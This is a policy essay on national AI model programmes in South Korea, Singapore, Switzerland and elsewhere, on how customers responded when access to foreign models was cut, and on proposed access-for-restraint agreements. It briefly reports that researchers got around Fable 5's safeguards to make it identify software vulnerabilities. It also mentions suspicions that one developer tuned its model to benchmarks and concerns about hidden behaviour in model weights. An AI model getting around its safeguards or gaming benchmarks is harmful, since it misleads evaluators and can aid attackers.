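The ministry cleared Upstage and SK Telecom and disqualified Naver. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* reproduces a briefing in which Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that a team must start with untrained weights and train them itself. He said that using an outside encoder was common and acceptable during development, but that Naver had kept the encoders' weights frozen. Naver said it had its own encoders and that the borrowed ones were a small part of the system.

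Because of the rule, the programme lost Naver, one of the country's most experienced developers, over a part that the company could apparently have replaced. NC AI, which had come last, also dropped out. When the ministry opened a vacant place to all applicants, neither company applied again.

Even the teams that passed had learned from foreign developers. The Asia Business Daily's *Independent K-Architecture Is Not Easy* found that none of the original five teams had presented an entirely independent design. The ministry banned borrowed weights but allowed borrowed designs, which blocked the easiest way to substitute a foreign model for a Korean one while preserving much of the help that published research gives developers.

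### The best score and the lowest rank

Motif Technologies, a startup with fewer than 30 employees, won the vacant place. Its Motif 3 model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of ability. Upstage scored 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31 (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The ministry eliminated Motif in August 2026.

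Ryu explained that Motif had done less well on usability and applicability, which counted heavily in that round (Money Today's *'National Representative AI' Selection Competition 'Dokpamo', Major Overhaul Next Year?* (2026)). Some critics suspected that Motif had tuned its model to the tests, but Artificial Analysis told the ministry it could find no evidence of this. Kan and colleagues called the result baffling and estimated that all the computing for Motif 3, including experiments, cost only about $15 million. If that is right, a government can get a respectable model built from scratch for a small fraction of what South Korea set aside, although the estimate excludes salaries and the published research Motif could draw on.

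LG, which had the lowest benchmark score of the four, released a much improved model, K-EXAONE 2.5, in November. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026) reports LG's own score of 74.6 on an office automation test, compared with 74.9 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 71.6 for Zhipu's GLM 5.3. However, 이's *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* points out that Flash is a lighter model than DeepSeek's best, and that GLM was ahead on three of the four tests LG published. The previous version, K-EXAONE 2.0, has 750 billion parameters, so a lack of size does not explain why LG is behind.

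Independent scores are worse. On 2 December 2026 the main Korean models scored between 8 and 14 on a new version of the Artificial Analysis index, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 66, according to ITHome's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分*. The new scores aren't comparable with August's, Motif was not on the list, and index points aren't percentages of ability. Still, it is hard to read these scores as 95% of the frontier.

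### Guaranteed users and a second programme

The South Korean government is also creating demand for Korean models. It plans to launch a free public AI service on 15 December, run by groups led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao. ITHome reports that each group must use its own Korean-trained models for at least half of its model use and other Korean companies' models for at least another 30%. The groups may make limited use of foreign models, but not with public money. SK Telecom will close the chatbot based on foreign models in its existing AI service, which has more than 10 million monthly users (The Korea Times' *Korea to debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up competition with Pickle* (2026)).

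The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the service would be almost 90% as good as some foreign paid ones. He may be right, since tasks such as issuing a tax certificate don't need a frontier model. But heavy use of the service won't show that people prefer Korean models, because the rules determine which models they get.

The Korean government has concluded that the competition is too small to reach the frontier. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, describes a second programme worth 4.7 trillion won, about ten times the public budget of the first project. Of this, 3.9 trillion is for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion is for training data. The state will take an equity stake, and participating companies must match its investment.

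Ryu said that officials and companies had come to see the race differently since Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April 2026. The first programme began a year before the US order of June 2026 that restricted access to a leading model. Neither programme started as a response to that order, though it may have strengthened support for the second. According to the official account, the government started the second programme after seeing what a foreign model could do. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model of a race, a state takes fewer risks when it learns that a rival is far ahead. In this case the government spent more, perhaps because it hopes to catch up with China's open-weight models rather than win the race.

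### Singapore's changing foundations

Singapore, by contrast, now does less of the training of its models itself. In 2023 it launched a national programme with S$70 million to be shared between two families of models, SEA-LION for Southeast Asian languages and MERaLiON for speech. *National Multimodal LLM Programme*, a page by IMDA, the government agency in charge, lists the aims as local talent, an AI industry, and a trusted environment for AI that includes a model suited to the region. In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, Tan (2025), a Singaporean minister, said that SEA-LION is not a frontier model.

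AI Singapore trained the first version of its SEA-LION models from scratch, partly to avoid copyright problems. Computer Weekly reports that Meta had not disclosed what data it used to train Llama 2, the obvious alternative. Leslie Teo, who led the work, also rejected data of doubtful origin and accepted that the models "will not be as good", according to CDOTrends' *Singapore Wants To Train Its Sea-Lion AI Model Ethically*.

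Later versions started from other developers' weights.

| SEA-LION version | Starting point | Training by AI Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Full pretraining |
| 3 | Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B | Continued pretraining on about 200 billion tokens |
| 4, Qwen variant | Qwen3-32B | About 100 billion further tokens |
| 4.5, Qwen variant | Qwen3.6-27B | Post-training only |

Training the Qwen variant of version 4 on the 100 billion extra tokens took about 1.9 × 10²² operations, using a standard approximation of six operations per parameter per token. Alibaba had trained the base model on 36 trillion tokens, or 360 times as many, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Singapore thus got a much stronger model than it could have afforded to train from scratch. The model ranked first among open models under 200 billion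 parameters on a test of Southeast Asian languages. AI Singapore runs that test itself, so the ranking is better evidence of what the team values than of how other users would rate the model.

GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* reports that AI Singapore has built variants on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Qwen and Switzerland's Apertus. TechNode describes the choice of Qwen as a switch away from Meta, but the range of base models means the team doesn't depend on a single developer. If one stops publishing weights, the team can move its data and tests to another's model with little effort, as long as some developer still publishes them.

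SEA-LION looks like the clearest case of substitution in the three countries. The programme continued, but it switched from pretraining its own models to building on open weights. Its budget may have forced it to stop pretraining anyway, since S$70 million had to cover two families of models as well as training and research.

### Switzerland's open training run

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it from scratch on about 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages. The larger version has about as many parameters as a Llama model that Meta had given away more than a year earlier, and was trained on about as much text.

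By the same approximation, this took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than 300 times as many as Singapore added to Qwen. The price is hard to compare with other programmes' because the computing came from Alps, a public supercomputer that serves many research projects.

The Swiss team behind Apertus was trying to make a model that anyone could inspect and reproduce, rather than to beat the best open-weight models. It released the weights and training code, documented the data, and left out text from websites whose owners had opted out of AI training. A company that downloads Llama or Qwen gets the weights but none of the rest. Others' models were therefore a poor substitute for the Swiss team's purpose, however capable they were.

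Others can also build on a national model. AI Singapore used Apertus as the base for one variant of SEA-LION. This approach partly solved the problem that had led AI Singapore to train its first model from scratch, and it did not require another full training run.

### The Pentagon's in-house chatbots

The US Air Force gave up NIPRGPT, an in-house chatbot for its unclassified network, when commercial models became available. It had launched the chatbot in June 2024. About 80,000 people used it in the first three months and 700,000 by the time it closed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*.

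In December 2025 the Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil, which at first offered a version of Google's Gemini cleared for sensitive unclassified information. The Air Force shut NIPRGPT down on 31 December. Its secretary, Troy Meink, said that GenAI.mil would simplify the service's systems and phase out older ones (ExecutiveGov). The Pentagon soon added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT. *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform* (Harper, 2026) reports that by February 2026 more than a million people were using GenAI.mil and all the main services had made it their preferred platform. These included the Army, which had developed its own chatbot, CamoGPT, and had blocked NIPRGPT from its networks in April 2025 over cybersecurity and data concerns.

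The Air Force had never meant NIPRGPT to last, so this is not the simple substitution it appears to be. At the launch, officials called NIPRGPT a bridge to use "while larger commercial tools are navigating our intense security parameters" (Secretary of the Air Force Public Affairs' *Department of the Air Force launches NIPRGPT*). It was also a platform for using a language model and searching documents, and such a platform is much easier to make than a model. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether a government would drop a real programme to train models.

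Users lost their chat histories when the platform closed, and the Air Force provided no tool for exporting their work, according to DefenseScoop. Having several suppliers makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one of them, and its 2026 dispute with Anthropic made that precaution look sensible.

Hosted chatbots don't meet every armed force's needs. The Indian Navy, for example, has asked companies to develop a model that it would control completely, from the architecture to the training process. The request for proposals, iDEX's *Design and Development of Sovereign Multi-Modal Foundation Model*, calls for a model that can interpret sensor data and a version that runs on office computers without AI chips. Adapting an open-weight model might meet the need for the office version, but not the demand for complete control.

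### Counting national models

There seems to be no public count of national models, by country and year, that separates those trained from scratch from those adapted from others. Such a count would be hard to make, as the cases above show. Singapore trained the first version of SEA-LION from scratch but adapted others' models for later versions. Naver's disqualified system would fall between the two categories because it combined Naver's own language model with borrowed encoders. Japan's government funds both kinds of work under the single heading of developing foundation models. According to a document from the funding agency NEDO, one of these projects, by the company ABEJA, consists of continued pretraining and specialised training for models of up to 50 billion parameters.

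A count of government models would also miss every government that considered the available models and decided to rent one instead of building its own. Those are the cases where access did most to replace independent development. South Korea, Singapore and Switzerland are rich countries with strong universities, so their programmes are weak evidence of what a poorer government would do.

### Which needs access can satisfy

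Governments usually justify these programmes on grounds of language, security, control or industry. The programmes' results suggest that language is a weak reason to train a model from scratch. SEA-LION is built on Chinese and American models and does well in Southeast Asian languages. K-EXAONE 2.0, trained in South Korea, scored lower on specialist knowledge in Korean than DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, according to LG's own technical report. A neglected language most needs good text and people who can judge a model's answers, and a government can pay for both without paying for pretraining.

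Protecting data requires more than an ordinary API, but often doesn't require a national model. President Lee Jae Myung argued for public AI by saying that South Koreans should manage their own data, and cited a breach involving Claude Mythos (CNA's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says*). Running a foreign open-weight model on computers in Seoul would also keep the data in the country. The Pentagon relies on renting a secured version of a commercial service.

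Hosting a model's weights on its own computers doesn't solve every security problem for a government, because nobody can tell from the weights what the developer trained the model to do. A state that fears hidden behaviour, or wants to know whose text went into a model, has to control the training or use a model with a public training record, such as Apertus. If the state's concern is whose text was used, it doesn't matter much which country trained the model.

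The best argument for pretraining is control over future supply. Kan and colleagues point out that open licences are getting stricter and that a developer can stop publishing at any time, which would leave a country with an ageing model. They conclude that only pretraining on one's own chips removes the dependence. But South Korea plans to use Nvidia chips, and Kan and colleagues acknowledge that no domestic supplier offers comparable ones at scale. A Korean model would protect the country if Anthropic or Moonshot restricted access to their models. It would help much less if the US government restricted chip exports, although a model already trained would keep working.

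Access to others' models can't satisfy a government that wants a domestic AI industry for its own sake. *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, from the UK government, says the country must be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker", which is why its £500 million Sovereign AI fund invests in domestic companies. Germany's innovation agency is funding ten European teams to compete with leading developers (SPRIND, 2026). Sharing may still affect how governments should spend this money. A team that adapts open weights learns to prepare data, run post-training and test models, which covers most of what local companies will need. It doesn't learn to manage a large pretraining run, the skill a country would miss most if the supply of open models stopped.

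### The dispute over waste

*Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports two critics' doubts about the Korean programmes. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, said that once a frontier model exists, companies and public bodies will probably choose it over the national one, and he questioned whether the first project should continue. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University warned against paying twice for datasets and other resources, and suggested upgrading existing models. He added that the frontier will have moved by next year, so the government should say what it wants to achieve and by when.

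The Korea Times reported that Bae had already defended the first project on Facebook in late September, amid speculation that the government would end it. He argued that industry doesn't always need a huge frontier model, and that cost, speed, security and specialisation matter too. He is right, and Microsoft and Amazon have developed cheaper models for similar reasons. But his argument doesn't show that Korea has to train its specialised models from scratch. Thomson Reuters and AI Singapore adapt other developers' weights instead, which costs much less.

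A better defence is that the first project maintains South Korea's ability to build its own models. In the renting example from economic theory, a small backup team was worth its cost once the chance of losing access exceeded 20%, even though the team's model was only half as good. On that view, whether South Korea could run its hospitals and offices on K-EXAONE in an emergency matters more than how far the model trails Claude. Neither the ministry's rankings nor the published benchmarks test that directly. The ministry also says the people and technology from the first project will support the second.

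The defence is weaker for the frontier programme, since a backup doesn't need to match the world's best model. The programme's supporters have to argue that South Korea needs frontier capabilities, for example to find flaws in its software before attackers do, and that it can't count on foreign suppliers to provide them. Bae has made roughly this argument. It depends on whether suppliers would refuse, and on whether 10,000 chips are enough to catch up with companies that will have many more.

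The new programme could also leave South Korea with fewer independent developers. The competing teams told the ministry that working at the frontier would require pooling resources. One option is a single company that brings the leading developers together. The two finalists, to be chosen in February 2027, may join it or specialise in models for industry. If both join, several competing programmes will have been reduced to one, even though public spending on Korean models will have risen about tenfold.

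## Cases in which access was refused or withdrawn

South Korea and Singapore still had access to foreign models when they decided how much of a model to train. If access keeps a customer from building its own model, losing access should lead it to build one, though it could also switch to another supplier or do without.

Three such cases occurred in 2026. The US government cut off access to two Anthropic models, the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic, and OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor. Earlier, OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 but kept the weights private. The table shows how those affected responded.

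| Who lost access, or was about to | Build | Switch supplier | Do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | No clear case so far | Yes, some within hours | Yes, for almost 19 days or longer |
| Cursor, August 2026 | Already building | Not needed, since OpenAI relented | No |
| The Pentagon, February 2026 | No | Yes | No |
| Researchers who wanted GPT-3's weights, 2020–22 | Yes, a few groups | No equal model to switch to at first | Yes, most of them |

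### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to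 check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. That claim comes from Anthropic's own tests, and Anthropic wanted the order lifted. Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* cites press reports that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, and that officials also feared foreign developers would distil it. If those reports are right, the government was trying to stop access from helping foreign developers build their own models, as well as to prevent cyberattacks.

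The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, which Lutnick reserved the right to change "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that he withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. Fable 5 returned the next day. Foreign organisations in the Mythos programme had to wait longer, because Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to some US organisations and was still working with the government on access for the rest.

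The legal reasoning could matter for longer than the interruption did. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the order instead treated access through an API as requiring an export licence. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. One Anthropic customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

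If the department's interpretation stands, a foreign customer can't protect itself by switching from one American developer to another, since the government could restrict both. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials asked OpenAI that same month to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

Officials can also act quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the Anthropic order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The same month, two people told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies could use new frontier models. A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*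 (2026)). If the two people are right, a foreign company could be denied the next model as well as lose the one it already uses.

### How customers responded

According to Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, Dan Shipper described moving to OpenAI's Codex within hours, although his team had relied on Fable 5 for nearly all its coding work. By contrast, most companies in Marshall's survey that had replaced a model needed weeks of extra engineering. A programmer can simply open a different coding assistant, but a company that has built a model into its own product has to test and adjust everything around it.

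Few companies could have reached that stage with Fable 5, which had been public for only three days. Business Standard reported that developers and companies in India had just begun experimenting with it. They could also go back to Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.8. The order was therefore a mild test of losing a supplier. It would have been far more disruptive if it had covered every Anthropic model or come a year after the launch.

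The organisations using Mythos 5 had a harder time finding a replacement. Anthropic describes it as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. If that is correct, these organisations had to use something worse or wait, and the wait was longest for those outside the United States.

Nobody could have trained a comparable model in 19 days, so the fact that no customer did is weak evidence about the substitution effect. Customers' longer-term decisions are better evidence. One option for customers is to make switching easier before the next interruption. Thoughtworks gives the example of Fugu, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that sends each task to the most suitable of several models and lets customers exclude particular ones. This reduces dependence on any single developer without requiring the customer to train a frontier model. Thoughtworks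 also notes that a nationally owned model can break down like any other, so a country that replaces several foreign suppliers with one domestic model may get less reliable service.

### Foreign plans before and after the order

Foreign politicians quickly treated the order as an argument for national AI. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said it showed that whoever controls infrastructure can disconnect it at any moment, and the European Commission called it a clear example of why Europe needs more technological sovereignty. *Who controls access to AI?* (2026), a column in the South Korean newspaper Dong-Ilbo, reports both reactions and recommends that South Korea continue to build domestic models for defence and government, use models from several countries, and become so important to the AI supply chain that others hesitate to cut it off.

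Only some of what governments and companies have announced can be a response to the order, because several of the best-known plans are older.

| Date in 2026 | Plan | Before or after 12 June | What had been committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June | European Commission's Cloud and AI Development Act | Before | Nothing yet, as it was a proposed law |
| 8 June | British pledge of £400 million for national computing power | Before | A government pledge |
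| 8 June | Lumen Sovereign, a British model | Before | Time on an existing public supercomputer |
| 14 June | Indian fund of $5 billion a year | After | Nothing, as it was a suggestion in a public debate |
| 29 October | Investment in Cohere, a Canadian developer | After | Part of a private round with a target of CAD 7 billion |
| By December | South Korea's second model programme | After | 4.7 trillion won planned, with the programme to start in 2027 |

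The European proposal would sort cloud services for public bodies into four levels, from basic cybersecurity to full European ownership with no data leaving the EU. It could bring European developers more customers, but it covers government purchasing rather than model training. The Commission had already proposed the policy when it cited the Fable 5 episode to defend it.

India is the clearest case in which the order itself started a debate. Two days after the shutdown, *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reported proposals for the $5 billion fund and calls to adopt open-source models. Adopting open-source models amounts to switching suppliers and costs much less than the fund.

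The order's influence is less clear in the other two later plans. Cohere (2026) attributed its fundraising to growing demand for secure, sovereign AI, but a company raising money has an incentive to describe demand that way, and investors may have had other motives. South Korean officials trace their programme to the preview of Mythos in April, two months before the order, so the shutdown may only have made the expense easier to justify.

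People who sell national models also benefit from drawing attention to the risk that foreign providers will withdraw access. Thoughtworks reports that the chief executive of Upstage cited Anthropic's usage restrictions as an example of the danger of relying on a foreign provider. Upstage was competing for South Korean government support at the time. He may well be right about the danger, but his statement is poor evidence that customers have changed their plans.

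None of this shows that a government has begun training a model because of the order and paid for it. It may be too early to find one that has, since governments often need a year or more to approve a budget, choose a developer and buy chips. So far, the order seems to have strengthened support for existing plans more than it has created new ones.

### What Britain's Lumen Sovereign is

Accounts of Lumen Sovereign exaggerate how independent it is. Cosine, a British startup, announced the model four days before the order, with BAE Systems, HSBC, BT and other large organisations as partners. Cosine calls it Britain's first fully sovereign frontier model and aims to finish it in late 2026.

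Thoughtworks describes the model as backed by £500 million in government funding. According to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*, that is the size of the whole British Sovereign AI programme, which supports many startups. Successful companies can get up to a million hours of chip time on the Isambard-AI supercomputer. Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) gives the company's computing budget as 500,000 hours, which would be worth $1.5 million at an assumed price of $3 an hour. The partners signed a memorandum of understanding to help define the model's uses, security and governance, which is not a commitment to fund it.

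Accounts also differ on how much of the model is new. FinTech Global's *Cosine builds UK’s first sovereign frontier AI model* (2026) says Cosine will build it from scratch, unlike models fine-tuned from open-source ones. Cosine's own technical description says it will take a "known-good" architecture, "upcycle" it to a larger size and apply continual pretraining. Upcycling normally means copying parts of a trained model to make a bigger one, then training the result further. Continual pretraining also implies starting from existing weights.

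Cosine doesn't name the model Lumen Sovereign starts from. Its earlier model, Lumen Outpost, was an adapted version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, according to Hugging Face's *lumen-outpost-2026-04-27* (2026). Both Kimi K2.6 and the architecture Cosine plans to expand can take in 256,000 tokens at a time and use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. Many models share these features, so they don't prove that Lumen Sovereign also starts from Kimi.

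The computing budget supports the view that Cosine is adapting an existing model. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed, 500,000 chip-hours provide about 7 × 10²³ operations. That is nearly 40 times what AI Singapore used to continue Qwen's pretraining, but about a ninth of what the Swiss team used to train Apertus from scratch. Apertus was not a frontier model.

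Lumen Sovereign would protect its customers from losing access even if the original weights came from China. A bank or defence company could run it on its own computers without an internet connection, and an order like the one in June could not switch it off. Prospect's *Trump’s Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026) predicted that American restrictions would push governments to develop their own tools, perhaps with Chinese code. Building tools this way reduces dependence on the United States, but the next version may depend on whether a Chinese developer publishes another good model.

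The Next Web's *Britain's Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE* reported that British companies were already anxious about relying on American AI before the order. The risk of losing access can therefore encourage independent development even when no access is withdrawn, so its effect is hard to detect by comparing plans from before and after 12 June.

### Cursor's reprieve

OpenAI gave Cursor much more warning. On 28 August 2026 it announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models because SpaceX, which develops the competing Grok models, had bought Cursor. It proposed 12 November as the final day.

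Cursor had already released Composer 2, its adapted version of Moonshot's Kimi, five months before the announcement, so OpenAI's decision can't explain that model. The larger model that Cursor is training from scratch relies on SpaceX's computers, so the takeover that put Cursor's access to OpenAI at risk also made it easier for Cursor to develop its own models.

Cursor didn't have to replace OpenAI, because the two companies reached a new agreement in December. The Standard described this as the reversal of a plan to cut access, which suggests that OpenAI did not cut off access on 12 November.

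Having its own models may have helped Cursor get this result, as economic theory would predict. If OpenAI had withdrawn its models, Cursor could still have offered customers Composer and Anthropic's models, so OpenAI would have lost revenue without putting a competitor out of business. But neither company has explained the reversal that way, and OpenAI also got stronger protections over the use of its models, which probably make distillation harder.

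### The Pentagon changes suppliers

The US Defense Department ended its relationship with Anthropic after the company limited what the military could do with its Claude models. In July 2025 the department had given Anthropic and three other AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. In negotiations the following February, Anthropic asked that the military not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, insisted on "any lawful use", according to Prospect.

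On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months to phase it out where necessary. Defense Secretary Hegseth designated the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that a federal court in California permanently blocked one version of the designation in August, finding that the Defense Department had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. In September an appeals court upheld another version, which allows the department to keep removing Anthropic's products from its systems.

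The department responded by switching suppliers, and by 1 May it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems. Harris and Cho don't mention any attempt to train a government model as a replacement. The department was well placed to switch because it already offered its staff several developers' models through GenAI.mil.

This doesn't show that a foreign government would do the same. The Pentagon can choose among several leading developers that are all under American law, and it has far more influence over them than a foreign customer does. It could also probably have kept Claude by accepting Anthropic's two exceptions. A customer has more reason to build its own model when every supplier insists on the same unacceptable condition.

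Losing this customer directly cost Anthropic little. The $200 million contract was equal to about 1.4% of the $14 billion annual revenue rate the company reported in February, and that rate rose to $47 billion in May. The indirect cost could have been larger, because some defence contractors also stopped using Claude. Harris and Cho also note that Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store the day after the government's announcement. A supplier with many other customers can refuse some uses without losing much of its revenue, so even a very large buyer may have trouble changing the supplier's terms.

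### Rebuilding GPT-3

The most direct attempts to build a replacement came after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. OpenAI published a paper but did not release the model's weights. Developers had to apply to use it through an API, and in September Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to the underlying technology.

Three groups set out to make comparable models available to researchers:

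- EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who met online, formed in July 2020 to reproduce GPT-3. Its members argued that independent researchers, including those working on AI safety, needed large models they could examine. They released a model with 6 billion parameters in 2021 and one with 20 billion in February 2022, about a ninth the size of GPT-3.
- Meta released OPT in May 2022, with a largest version the same size as GPT-3. It said that researchers who could reach such models only through an API had trouble studying why they worked and how to reduce bias and toxic answers. It gave researchers the weights of the largest version on request, for non-commercial use.
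- BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers coordinated by Hugging Face, released BLOOM in July 2022. The model had 176 billion parameters and covered 46 human languages. The researchers trained it on a French public supercomputer and wanted to develop a large model in the open, with more languages and more people involved than in a company's project.

OpenAI dropped the waiting list for its API in November 2021, before Meta and BigScience finished their models. By then, most people who wanted GPT-3 to write text could pay for it. But API access did not satisfy researchers who wanted to inspect or modify a model, and no other developer was offering equivalent weights. These researchers built their own models because the available access didn't meet their needs, whereas Shipper's team could get what it needed from another supplier.

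OpenAI also made these projects easier by publishing a paper that described GPT-3's design and much of its training, so the replicators already knew that a model of this kind would work. They benefited from what OpenAI had shared before it became more restrictive, as British nuclear scientists benefited from earlier American sharing after the cut-off of 1946.

It is hard to know how many of these models would have existed if OpenAI had released GPT-3's weights. EleutherAI is the clearest response to GPT-3, since the group was founded to reproduce it. Meta already had a large AI laboratory and would probably have trained big language models for its own reasons, but it might not have matched GPT-3's size or shared them with outside researchers.

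Building a replacement was also much cheaper relative to the frontier than it is today. The French government's grant of computing time for BLOOM was worth roughly €3 million. South Korea plans to spend about a thousand times as much on a programme that might still not catch up with the frontier. A volunteer group that loses access to a frontier model in 2026 is more likely to start from published weights than to repeat what EleutherAI tried.

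### Leicht's case for a national frontier model

Within days of the June order, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, made the most ambitious version of the argument for building. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) argues that a government needs its own frontier model, whatever the cost, if the best models give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage over countries with slightly weaker ones, and if the United States is too unpredictable for its allies to rely on. He thinks the order supports the second claim particularly well, because the administration was trying to solve a domestic security problem and barely considered the effect on allies, which means a country could lose access without having done anything to provoke Washington.

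Leicht dismisses cheaper national models as "sovereignty theatre" under these conditions. A model like Lumen Sovereign would protect a country's ordinary services but not its position against a country with a much stronger system. So a backup that is sensible for a company could be inadequate for a government that fears an attack by a frontier model.

He is not convinced that the conditions hold, and he sets out the main objections himself:

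- A model slightly behind the frontier may be enough, in which case a country could follow the leaders at much lower cost.
- The United States may turn out to be more reliable than it looked in June, and allies may be able to negotiate secure access. Leicht still considers this the best option.
- The current way of building AI may fail, which would give countries that pursue other methods a chance to catch up.
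- Even rich companies close to the frontier are struggling to compete. Leicht cites xAI, which was renting computing power to Anthropic, and the internal troubles of Meta's AI laboratory.

Events in the rest of June give some support to the first two objections. Leicht wrote before anyone knew that the order would last only 19 days. That is about 5% of a year, and the company in the renting example would build only if the chance of losing a year's access reached 43%. Users could also switch to other models that were nearly as good for most work. But a government may care less about the average loss of access than about losing it during a war or a cyberattack, when the United States might want to keep the best models for itself. A short interruption in peacetime is weak evidence about that risk.

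Leicht also doubts that any country outside the United States and China could do this alone. He suggests a coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia, which could share the cost and resist American pressure. Britain, Japan and South Korea would bring valuable skills and chip supply chains, but he thinks they depend too much on the United States to be reliable members.

Even the smaller coalition could break up, because Washington could offer one member large data centres and an exemption from export controls if it left. The offer would deliberately use the substitution effect, since secure access for one country would draw money and staff away from the project meant to make all of them independent. Leicht proposes that members commit most of their funding, researchers and computing power in advance, so that a government tempted by such an offer would have little left to take with it.

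## Proposed agreements that exchange AI access for restraint

Leicht's coalition would build a frontier model because its members couldn't count on American ones. Other writers also assume this distrust and ask what a leading state could offer to persuade others not to build their own. Their proposals rest on reasoning about incentives, which can show why a deal might appeal to both sides but not whether it would last.

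### What each side would get

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning, Clare et al., Centre for the Governance of AI, 2025) gives three motives for sharing AI resources, access or money. The first two are economic growth in poorer countries and technological self-determination, meaning a country's ability to develop and regulate technology without undue outside control. The third is geopolitical, and is the only one that requires something in return, since a leading state may want diplomatic support or want others to join a safety agreement.

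These motives can conflict. A country that gives up training its own models in exchange for access may grow faster but lose self-determination. Dennis and colleagues warn about terms that forbid competing models or require the recipient to use the supplier's cloud. They cite the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, under which many transfers of green technology came with intellectual property clauses that made it hard for recipients to adapt the technology to local conditions.

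Dennis and colleagues also argue that sharing could slow a race. If a leading state credibly promises to share the benefits of AI, another state may gain more by cutting its own AI investment and accepting those benefits than by entering a race it could easily lose. The substitution effect is the purpose of such a deal. But they add that sharing technology could narrow the gap between states and draw one into a race it would otherwise have avoided. Monitored access is less likely to do this than chips or training methods. Money falls in between, since a government can spend it on chips.

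Ho and colleagues propose a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international partnership of governments and companies. It would buy access to AI systems from leading developers, or pay for new systems, and share that technology with its members. In the more speculative version, states could join only if they agreed to regulate AI more strictly or to limit its military use. Ho and colleagues compare the Collaborative with the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank. Members could still train civilian models, so these membership conditions would restrict independent development less than a promise to stop all frontier training.

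### Benefits or power

A state that gives up a serious AI programme may want more than access to AI in return. *Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) distinguishes between sharing benefits and sharing power. Sharing power changes the balance of power between supplier and recipient, while sharing benefits leaves it roughly as it was. Money, medical technology and monitored access to a model are usually benefits. Model weights, offensive military technology and a veto over how the leading state develops or uses AI are forms of power.

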